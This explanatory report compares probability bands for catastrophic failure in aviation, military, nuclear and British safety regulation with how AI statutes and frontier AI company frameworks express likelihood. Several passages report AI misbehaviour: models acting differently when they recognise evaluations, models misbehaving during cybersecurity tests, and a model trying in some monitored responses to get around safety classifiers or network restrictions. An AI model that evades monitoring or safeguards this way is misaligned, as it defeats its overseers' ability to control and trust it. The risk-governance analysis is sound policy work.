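# Probability Bands for Catastrophic Failure in AI Safety Standards

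## What a probability band for catastrophic failure states

A probability band is a range of probabilities, usually one power of ten wide, to which a safety standard attaches a name and a set of requirements. A typical band runs from one in ten million to one in a million per hour. Standards in aviation, nuclear power, defence and industrial control use bands to match the effort put into a system to the harm it could do. An engineer works out how bad a failure would be, looks up how rare the standard requires it to be, and collects evidence that it is that rare. Worse failures are assigned lower bands, and the regulator will want more evidence for them.

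*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes early attempts to apply methods of this kind to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. The AI company Anthropic named two sources of catastrophe in its first safety policy, in 2023, and *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) later examined them. The first is misuse, where someone uses a model to help make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or to carry out a cyberattack. The second is autonomy, now more often called loss of control, where a system copies itself and behaves unpredictably without anyone intending harm. Anthropic counted an event as catastrophic if a model directly caused something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in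 damage. Some AI statutes have since set their own severity limits.

### The five parts of a band

A complete band has five parts: the failure event, the severity limit, the exposure unit, the numerical bounds and the required confidence. Aviation has a well-developed example from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airplanes in the United States. Its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), pairs each grade of severity with a band. In the table, 10⁻⁹ means one in a billion.

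| Severity | Typical effect | Name of the band | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

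The bottom row has all five parts. The failure event is a "failure condition", which the FAA defines by its effect on the airplane and on people, whatever combination of faults and errors led to it. The severity limit is two deaths. The exposure unit is the flight hour, averaged over all airplanes of the type. Engineers predict how many times the condition will occur over the entire operating life of those airplanes and divide by the total hours they will fly. The edge is 10⁻⁹. The FAA describes the required confidence in words. The manufacturer should make a "sufficiently conservative showing" that the condition will not occur in service, should justify its assumptions and data sources, and in general cannot rely on a calculation alone.

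Without a stated event, "one in a billion per flight hour" could apply to a single failure condition or to all of them together. The International Federation of Airworthiness assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. If each has a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the probability for the whole aircraft is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times higher.

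Without the severity limit, the word "catastrophic" has no fixed meaning. Under the US military's standard for equipment safety, MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), one death is catastrophic, and so is a loss of $10 million with nobody hurt. A $20 million drone that crashes in an empty desert would therefore be a catastrophe by the 2012 military definition, but not by the FAA's. (The Department of Defense amended the standard in 2023, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec.)

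Some real standards have failed to specify the exposure unit. In their 2005 briefing *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*, McAllister and Turner point out that an earlier edition of the military standard had numerical probability levels but didn't say whether they applied to one item or a whole fleet. If each missile in a stockpile of 10,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident in the stockpile is about one in a hundred.

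A band's name is ambiguous without its numerical limits, because standards can define the same name differently. The FAA defines "remote" as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. In the Department of Defense's example table, it means 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ for whatever exposure the user has chosen.

The required level of confidence is the easiest part to overlook. An engineer's best estimate for a failure might be 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, though she cannot rule out a true rate of 10⁻⁸. Her system is inside the "extremely improbable" band if the standard calls for a best estimate, but the same evidence puts it outside the band if the standard calls for a limit that she is 95% sure the true rate is below.

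### Why the edges are powers of ten

Estimates of very rare failures are too rough to support finer divisions. The FAA accepts a calculated value within a factor of three of 10⁻⁹ as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹, and may accept a larger factor case by case, because many features of the method influence the result when probabilities are that low. A band edge at 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ would separate systems that no analyst can tell apart. Ziosi and colleagues warn more generally that numerical risk scores are easy to compare and add up but can leave out the underlying uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

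Finer divisions are also of little use. A standard can require only a handful of different things of an engineer, so it needs only a handful of bands. IEC 61508, the main standard for industrial safety functions, has four, which it calls safety integrity levels.

The rest is convention. McAllister and Turner write that the numbers in the military standard were "done by committee (like a camel)". The committee did not have enough named levels to go down one power of ten at a time, so it skipped from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. The bottom edge came from munitions, where one in a million had seemed unattainably rare. As a result of the skip, hazards with probabilities of 9 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ both count as "remote", although the first is about 800 times as likely as the second. The FAA's middle bands are two powers of ten wide, so probabilities within one band can differ by a factor of up to 100.

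### Converting between exposure units

A change of exposure unit can move a system into a different band. Suppose that a system has a probability of 0.003 of failing catastrophically in any given year, and that the probability is the same every year whatever happened before. The system gets through one year with probability 0.997 and through five years with probability 0.997⁵, or about 0.985. The probability of at least one failure in five years is then

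1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵ ≈ 0.0149,

which is very nearly 5 × 0.003 = 0.015. The yearly figure lies in the band from 0.001 to 0.01, and the five-year figure lies in the next band up, from 0.01 to 0.1. Counted per month, the same system has a probability of about 0.00025 and drops to the band below. A developer who can pick the exposure unit can pick the band.

Multiplying the annual probability by the number of years is a shortcut that works only when the result is small. At 0.3 per year, it gives 1.5 over five years, which is above the maximum probability of 1, while the full formula gives 0.83.

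Limits from different industries also need to be converted to the same unit of time before anyone compares them. Ziosi and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for US aviation. For the UK nuclear industry, they cite a risk of death of one in 10,000 per plant-year, above which the risk is unacceptable. A year has 8,760 hours, so the aviation limit is about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per year of continuous flight. That is about 11 times stricter than the nuclear limit, not 100,000 times as the unconverted figures suggest, though the two limits still concern different events.

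Some hazards do not grow with flight time. Landing gear, for example, has to come down once per flight, however long the flight is. MathPages, a website on mathematics, compares two systems that both just meet 10⁻⁹ per flight hour on ten-hour flights, one with a hazard proportional to flight time and the other with a fixed hazard per flight. On an airplane that makes two-hour flights, the first system stays at 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second system's fixed hazard is spread over a fifth as many hours, so its rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fivefold increase that exceeds the factor of three the FAA normally allows.

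Tiny probabilities also add up over a large fleet. The expected number of events is the probability per hour times the total hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, 10 million flight hours give 0.01 expected events, or a chance of about one in a hundred. Now take an imaginary fleet of 5,000 airplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years:

5,000 × 3,000 × 30 × 10⁻⁹ = 0.45 expected events.

That figure is for one failure condition, and it amounts to a 36% chance of at least one catastrophe. With 100 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes across the fleet would be 45. For a big enough fleet, the numerical limit is therefore looser than the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is a condition that nobody expects to occur in the whole life of all airplanes of a type. Failures would be even more frequent in software that millions of people use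 at once. An AI model that handled a billion requests a day, with a one-in-a-billion chance of serious failure on each, would fail seriously about once a day.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A probability of 0.003 can be a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is a proportion of trials, such as three in 1,000 similar valves failing each year, and anyone can check it by watching enough valves. A degree of belief is how strongly someone expects a single event, such as a catastrophe resulting from the release of a particular AI model. There is no population of identical releases in which to count catastrophes. If the catastrophe does not happen, that outcome is almost equally consistent with probabilities of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03.

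Most probability figures in safety engineering are partly frequencies and partly degrees of belief. The FAA's average probability per flight hour refers to a frequency across a fleet, but at certification most of the fleet's flying still lies ahead, so the figure is a prediction. That prediction is credible because many of the parts have long records in other airplanes. Frontier AI has less evidence of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues note that relevant historical data are absent for loss of control, and that where data are sparse or absent, analysts may have to turn to expert elicitation, the structured collection of experts' judgements. A band based on expert elicitation expresses degrees of belief, and a standard that accepts such a band should state this explicitly.

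The distinction also affects the arithmetic. Suppose 0.003 is now an engineer's degree of belief that a design contains a hidden flaw that would certainly cause a failure within the first year. A system that survives its first year does not have the flaw, so the probability of failure over five years is still 0.003, and multiplying it by five would be a mistake.

The two readings differ more when there are many copies. On either reading, a thousand copies have three expected failures in the first year. If the copies fail independently, their owner will see about three failures. If they all share the possible flaw, the owner will see no failures with probability 0.997 and a thousand failures with probability 0.003. Copies of an AI model share whatever flaws training left in it, so the second assumption is often more natural for them.

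### Targets and demonstrated results

A figure in a standard is a target, and writing it into a specification does not show that a system meets it. The Department of Defense uses a separate term, "target risk", for the level that a program manager plans to reach by adding safeguards. The program must then verify that the safeguards are in place and validate that they work, by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection. Accident reports from the field may later reveal that a known hazard is more dangerous than anyone had thought, and the responsible authority then has to decide again whether to accept the risk.

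A calculated failure probability is more than a target but less than a demonstration that the system meets it. The FAA treats meeting the numerical guidelines as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. It also has a design rule that, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. This rule protects against errors in the calculation. A manufacturer that describes a system as "10⁻⁹ per hour" could mean the figure it had to reach, the figure its engineers calculated, or a figure supported by experience in service, which is much the hardest to obtain.

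### What makes a band measurable

A band is measurable if the failure is an observable event, the standard specifies a procedure for estimating its probability, and independent assessors who follow the procedure reach the same band.

"Devastation directly caused by an AI model" is harder to observe than a plane crash, and Kasirzadeh raises two difficulties with this 2023 wording from Anthropic. Several models might together cause a catastrophe that none of them would have caused alone. A model might also contribute through a long chain of events, as when AI-assisted cyberwarfare leads to infrastructure failures in several countries. If investigators cannot agree on whether a given disaster counts, they cannot count the failures needed to calculate a rate.

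The Department of Defense calculates the probability of a mishap by dividing the actual or expected number of mishaps by a stated exposure, such as flight hours, miles driven or missile firings. Where the data do not exist, assessors use verbal descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item", so the result depends a good deal on who is assessing. The Department does not rely on probability for software, because the failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine at best and cannot be based on historical data. It instead grades software by the severity of the possible harm and by how much control the software has over the hardware.

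The FAA makes similar exceptions even in aviation. It exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability requirements because evacuations vary too much to determine the odds, and it asks for particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It also considers numerical estimates of crew and maintenance errors not currently feasible.

Kasirzadeh, borrowing from the social sciences, uses "reliability" to mean that different evaluators classify the same system in the same way. She separates it from validity, which is whether the classification reflects the real risk. Two assessors who rely on the same faulty model of an accident will agree and both be wrong. Agreement also means little if the assessors are not independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the scope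 of the work, and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

Wide bands make agreement easier because two estimates that differ by a factor of three will often fall in the same band. But agreement is harder near the edge of a band. If the edge is at 1 in a million, assessors who estimate 0.9 and 1.1 in a million will report different bands even though their estimates are practically the same. A standard therefore needs a rule for estimates that narrowly miss a band, such as the FAA's factor of three.

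## What AI laws and company frameworks say about likelihood

The main AI laws and company frameworks set no numerical limit on the probability of a catastrophe. California and New York describe the severity of the harm in numbers and its likelihood in words. The European Union's code of practice requires companies to estimate the probability, but they may do so in words and must then judge a model mostly by what it can do. The companies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs extra safeguards.

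### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. The Code is voluntary, according to a statement by its chairs in *AI Act Documents*, and following it does not prove that a company complies with the Act.

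Before putting a model on the market, a company that has signed the Code identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for them. It models each scenario using methods that are at least state of the art, and estimates "the probability and severity of harm". It then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, the company adds safeguards or restricts the release, and repeats the whole process.

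The estimate can take almost any form. Samwald and colleagues give three examples: a single word such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix that pairs "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a matrix that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. The last is close to what engineers call a probability band. The single word does not separate likelihood from severity, since "critical" could mean a probable accident or an improbable disaster. The Code also does not require an exposure unit, so a company could write "1–2%" without saying whether it means per year or over the life of the model.

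The company uses a different quantity to decide whether to accept a risk. It defines risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities", and may also include a model's propensities (what it tends to do), risk estimates or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above any the model has reached. The company must use tiers for four risks: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

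CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this step as comparing risk estimates with predefined criteria. But a probability of harm can't be compared directly with a level of ability, so someone has to argue that a model below a given tier would cause harm rarely enough. The Code gives this job to the company, which must justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The Code also leaves the company to define "acceptable".

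The company must also build in a safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that someone might get around. The company chooses the size of the margin. If it believes that a score of 80% on some test marks a dangerous model, for example, it could act at 75% or at 50%.

The company sends the European AI Office, which enforces these duties, a report with its risk estimates, a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. Officials can find flaws in that reasoning, but they can't show that the company has exceeded a probability limit, because the Code doesn't set one.

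The AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do mention probability. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" and to ensure that the risk remaining after safeguards is "judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no values for the thresholds. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a risk-management standard to support the article, but it covers high-risk systems, whereas most of the catastrophes feared from frontier AI would come from general-purpose models.

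### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.

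New York's RAISE Act now uses the same phrase and the same two figures. The version that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 set the limit at 100 deaths or serious injuries and would have barred a company from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill put no number on "unreasonable" either, but it would have made the size of the risk a reason not to release a model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California.

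These statutes supply two of the five parts of a band, the failure event and the severity limit, but omit the exposure unit, the numerical bounds and the required confidence. "Foreseeable" concerns whether a developer could have seen the harm coming, and "material" concerns whether the risk is big enough to matter. The statutory wording doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model helps to start a pandemic is material. One lawyer could argue that it is because a pandemic could kill millions, and another that nobody treats one in a million as material.

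The question may seldom reach a court, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep the risk below any particular level. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and to comply with that framework. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own thresholds, but the statute has no numerical limit for judging whether those thresholds are too high.

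### How the companies decide

One document can serve both regimes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It repeats the phrase "foreseeable and material" and gives the severity limit as more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses. (California counts serious injuries too. OpenAI's definition doesn't mention them, though it introduces its figures with "including", so it may cover more than it lists.)

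OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, and that its approach to harmful manipulation is at an early stage. It expresses these estimates as tiers that describe what a model could do or help someone do. A model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with basic technical training enough help, compared with the tools available in 2021, to create a known threat. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It considers the probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient when it assesses the residual risk. It deploys a model if that risk is within "acceptable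 levels", for which it gives no figure.

The framework is more definite about uncertainty in the tests. OpenAI treats the capability it draws out of a model in one round of testing as a lower bound, since users may later find better techniques. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Both rules are cautious about what a model can do, but neither gives a probability of harm. A company could be 95% sure that a model is below the second tier without knowing whether the yearly probability of an attack is one in a hundred or one in a million.

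The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same design. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, but it does not specify how much higher the risk has to be.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 attaches many numbers to the company's thresholds. Anthropic counts a score above 0.80 as notable on long tasks that test whether a model can plan the acquisition of a dangerous virus, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. For AI research, one of the signs Anthropic looks for is a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. These numbers measure what a model can do, and much more has to happen before a capability causes harm. One test measures whether models can get dangerous DNA past the screening of the companies that synthesize it, and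 Anthropic is not confident that a better score means more success in the real world.

### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic also publishes its judgments of likelihood in words. The longest series concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues ends its developers did not intend. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview as still very low but higher than for its previous models, and in July it repeated this rating for Opus 5.

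On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 changed the wording, rating the risk "low rather than very low". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

The section of the Opus 5 card that explains the rating gives no number for "very low", and the summary of the Opus 5.5 card gives none for "low". Neither passage specifies an exposure unit, so the risk could be per year, per model, or over the whole time these models are in use.

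It is also unclear whether Anthropic rated the same event for both models. For Opus 5, it rated the risk of "significantly harmful outcomes" that misaligned actions substantially enable as "very low". For Opus 5.5, it rated the risk of "catastrophic harm from misalignment" as "low". On an ordinary reading, catastrophes are only some of all significantly harmful outcomes, so the same model should get a lower rating under the later wording. If Anthropic did mean different events, the shift from "very low" to "low" understates the increase in assessed risk.

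The reason for the shift is also ambiguous. Anthropic attributes it to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Suppose the company's best estimate had been 0.1%, and it had been fairly sure the true figure was below 0.3%. The incidents might have raised the best estimate to 0.5%, or they might have left it at 0.1% but meant that Anthropic could no longer rule out 3%. A one-word rating of likelihood can't show which of these happened.

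The risk can also change while its label stays the same. "Very low, but higher than before" reports a rise within one band, but not how close the risk is to the next band. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argued that alignment risk was rising because capabilities were improving faster than alignment techniques, and that the lack of a disaster so far was only modest evidence against this. The change to "low" some months later fits his view, though it could equally reflect what Anthropic learned about models it already had.

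Anthropic based much of its rating for Opus 5 on a comparison with Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying properties, so Anthropic gave it the same rating. This is reasonable, and the EU Code has a similar provision for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. But any mistake in the earlier rating carries over to the new one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report of the same name, describes a related problem with weapons risk. Anthropic revised its rating for known chemical and biological agents after disclosing that its classifiers, the programs that block dangerous exchanges, had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months.

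Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the fullest statement of the reasoning. Its case on misalignment is a structured chain of verbal claims, one of which is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four claims support this one, each based on different evidence. Two are that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two are that it is "somewhat unlikely".

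How strong the combined claim should be depends on numbers that the words leave out. Imagine an assessor who starts at even odds. Suppose that each "unlikely" line of evidence would, on its own, bring her down to 20%, and each "somewhat unlikely" line to 30%. In odds, these are 1 to 4 and 3 to 7. If the four lines are independent, she can multiply them:

1/4 × 3/7 × 3/7 × 1/4 ≈ 0.0115,

which is a probability of about 1%. If the four lines all rest on the same assumption, for instance that models behave in tests as they do in use, then the last three add nothing to the first and she should stay near 20%. "Very unlikely" could describe either result. Anthropic does list among the limitations of its case that models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes, and this would weaken several lines at once.

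The Opus 5 card contains one measured frequency of misbehaviour. When Anthropic monitored its own internal use of the model, Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of responses. Someone with access to the records could check this figure, because it counts an observable event per monitored response. At the 0.01% limit, a million responses would contain 100 such attempts. The card gives no comparable figure for catastrophes because Anthropic has not observed any.

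### How readers understand probability words

Verbal ratings are a problem partly because people interpret them differently. The best-known evidence comes from Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the Central Intelligence Agency's national estimates. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he recalled a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance of an attack, but a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

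Defining a probability word in writing does not ensure that readers understand it as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines its probability words numerically, so "very unlikely" means a probability of at most 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what probabilities they thought such words meant in sentences from IPCC reports. The volunteers' numbers tended to be closer to 50% than the official ones. Answers were closer to the IPCC's definitions when the sentences included the numerical range next to the word.

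Professional scales also conflict. In the US intelligence community's analytic standards, "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, so a 15% chance is very unlikely to an intelligence analyst but not to the IPCC. On European medicine leaflets, a "very rare" side effect affects fewer than one patient in 10,000. The FAA's "extremely improbable" means one in a billion per flight hour. Readers who use these scales to interpret Anthropic's "very low" will arrive at figures that can differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

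A company could remove this confusion with a short table that gives each likelihood word a range and an exposure unit. Outsiders could then see which claim the company had made, and notice when two companies used "low" for risks that differ by a factor of 100, though the table would not improve the estimates themselves.

### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

The alternative to a capability threshold is a risk threshold, a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare the two in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. In their example, a risk threshold limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled because they refer to the harm that people care about. A capability matters only because of the harm it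 could lead to, and the same capability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one behind good safeguards.

They object to risk thresholds on practical grounds, because estimates of the risk from AI are too unreliable to decide a release. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, similarly considers risk thresholds attractive in theory but thinks the risks are too hard to quantify for companies to depend on them.

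An invented example shows how the derivation would work. Suppose that society will tolerate a model that adds at most one in 10,000 per year to the probability of a biological attack with more than 50 deaths, and that ten groups a year attempt such an attack. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by no more than one in 100,000, since

10 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000.

The company would set its capability threshold at the test result where it expects a model to give that much help. If 100 groups a year attempt an attack, the permitted increase falls to one in a million per group, but the company can't learn how many groups there are by testing the model.

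The main criticism of relying on capability thresholds alone is that they hide an unstated risk tolerance, and the same arithmetic, run backwards, supports it. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards only when a model gives novices "significant" help, and a model just below that line raises each group's chance of success by one in 1,000. With ten groups, the company has accepted an added risk of about one in 100 per year, though it never wrote that number down and its board may never have seen it. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual order of risk management, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before it analyses any risks. A framework that begins with capability tiers skips this step or keeps the result private.

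A company could reply that the one-in-100 figure is fictitious because it comes from guesses about how many groups there are and how much the model helps them, and that publishing it would give those guesses undeserved authority. A risk threshold could also be easier to game, since a developer that wants to release a model can choose favourable guesses. These are good reasons not to let a rough estimate decide a release, but weaker reasons not to publish a risk tolerance. A company can state the level of risk it would refuse to impose on the public without claiming to measure the risk precisely, and others can then ask whether its capability thresholds are strict enough.

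The case for capability thresholds also depends on companies being able to measure capability reliably, which has become harder since 2024. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of Anthropic's automated research tasks, so Anthropic no longer treats those tasks as evidence that a model falls short of its AI research threshold. It relies mainly on its staff's experience that the model cannot replace them. In biology, Opus 5 did about as well as the stronger model Mythos 5 on automated tests, so a threshold based on those tests would not have distinguished them. When Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins, Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second.

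Risk estimates share this difficulty because capability is one of their inputs. They will usually be less certain than capability estimates, so Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's order of reliance still makes sense. The three authors recommend starting with an explicit risk threshold, a step companies have mostly left out. They think regulators are the most legitimate actors to set one, since a company that chooses its own tolerance weighs its profits against other people's lives. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code all leave that choice to the company.

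## How regulators choose a tolerable probability

In aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry, public authorities choose the tolerable level of risk and companies have to meet it. Authorities cannot determine this level by measurement. Accident records may show that one way of generating electricity kills more people than another, but not how many deaths a year a country should accept for its electricity. Once a regulator has chosen an overall limit, engineers can work out what each machine and part has to achieve.

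### One in a billion per flight hour

The FAA's scale runs from failures with no effect on safety, which have no probability limit, to catastrophic failures, which have a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA has harmonised this scale with that of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

The figure for catastrophes goes back to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the airplane's systems, and concluded that system failures should cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators came to see as impractical. They therefore assumed that an airplane has at most 100 catastrophic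 failure conditions and gave each one an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The social choice in this derivation was to accept the existing accident rate as good enough for a new airplane. If the regulators had wanted Concorde to be ten times safer than other airliners, the same arithmetic would have given 10⁻¹⁰. The result is just as sensitive to the assumed number of failure conditions. If an airplane has 1,000 of them and each just meets the limit, system failures alone will cause one severe accident per million hours, the rate the regulators started with for all causes combined.

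The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982. It has kept the 10⁻⁹ figure because airplanes designed under the whole set of rules, including the ban on catastrophic single failures, have had an acceptable safety record. It does not treat the figure as a goal for the accident rate, and a manufacturer can't rely on a calculated 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure happens. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities, although a small aircraft may have far fewer than 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

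### The American nuclear safety goals

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) chose a tolerable probability, it started from the other risks in people's lives. In 1954, Congress required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power without defining the term. Regulators began to put a number on the risk they were accepting only after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. In the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), which recounts this history, Hossein Nourbakhsh calls setting safety criteria a "predominantly social and political task".

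The proposals from that period support his view. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, suggested limiting a person's annual risk of death from a plant to one in 10,000, arguing that people normally accept everyday risks of that size. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, suggested a limit of one in 100,000 for the same reactors in the same year.

In 1986, the NRC adopted two goals that were stricter than either. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Later industry guidance converts these goals to annual risks of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for prompt death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for fatal cancer, which imply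 background risks of about one in 2,000 per year for accidents and one in 500 for cancer.

Many industry commenters wanted 1% instead of 0.1%. The NRC reasoned that 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern about it, but said that a plant above 0.1% would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk. Choosing 0.1% was a judgment about what neighbours should have to worry about, and a different commission could have chosen 1% from the same data.

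The health goals are awkward to apply to a single plant, because a neighbour's risk depends on the weather and the evacuation as well as on the reactor. The NRC therefore also uses limits on events at the plant itself.

| Event | Limit per reactor-year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt death of an average person within one mile | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Health goal, as industry guidance converts it |
| Fatal cancer in an average person within ten miles | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Health goal, as industry guidance converts it |
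| Severe damage to the reactor core | 10⁻⁴ | Benchmark for judging regulations and plant changes |
| Large release before people nearby can evacuate | 10⁻⁵ | Guideline for judging plant changes |
| Large release of any kind | 10⁻⁶ | Guideline from 1986 that the NRC never fully defined |

For some new reactor designs, the NRC wanted the containment, the strong shell around the reactor, to fail in at most one in ten core-damage accidents. Multiplying the table's 10⁻⁴ limit for core damage by 1/10 gives its 10⁻⁵ limit for a large release. In 1997, the NRC's staff reached the same figure for early releases by working back from the goal for prompt deaths. A plant with a 10⁻⁵ yearly probability of such a release meets the goal if the release gives the average person within a mile at most a one-in-20 chance of dying, since 10⁻⁵ × 1/20 = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

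The NRC staff spent several years trying to define "large" for the limit of 10⁻⁶ on any large release. Every definition they tried made the limit far stricter than the health goals it was supposed to serve, and the NRC ended the work in 1993.

The NRC uses the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations are strict enough. None of these figures is a licensing requirement, because the NRC decided in 1990 that calculated accident probabilities were too uncertain for that use.

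The goals also leave out some harms. They cover deaths but not contaminated land, even though the staff pointed out after Chernobyl how much contamination can harm a society. The NRC's 1983 version excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". The same exclusion in an AI standard would leave out misuse, one of the two main sources of catastrophe that AI companies name.

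### Britain's three regions

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, first published its approach for nuclear power stations, after Sir Frank Layfield recommended doing so in his report on a proposed reactor. Some experts thought the figures were too uncertain and too difficult for the public, but HSE believed people ought to have an accurate account of important industrial risks. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other industries. It divides risks into three regions.

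| Region | One person's risk of death per year | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between the other two regions | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in a million | Keep the risk there |

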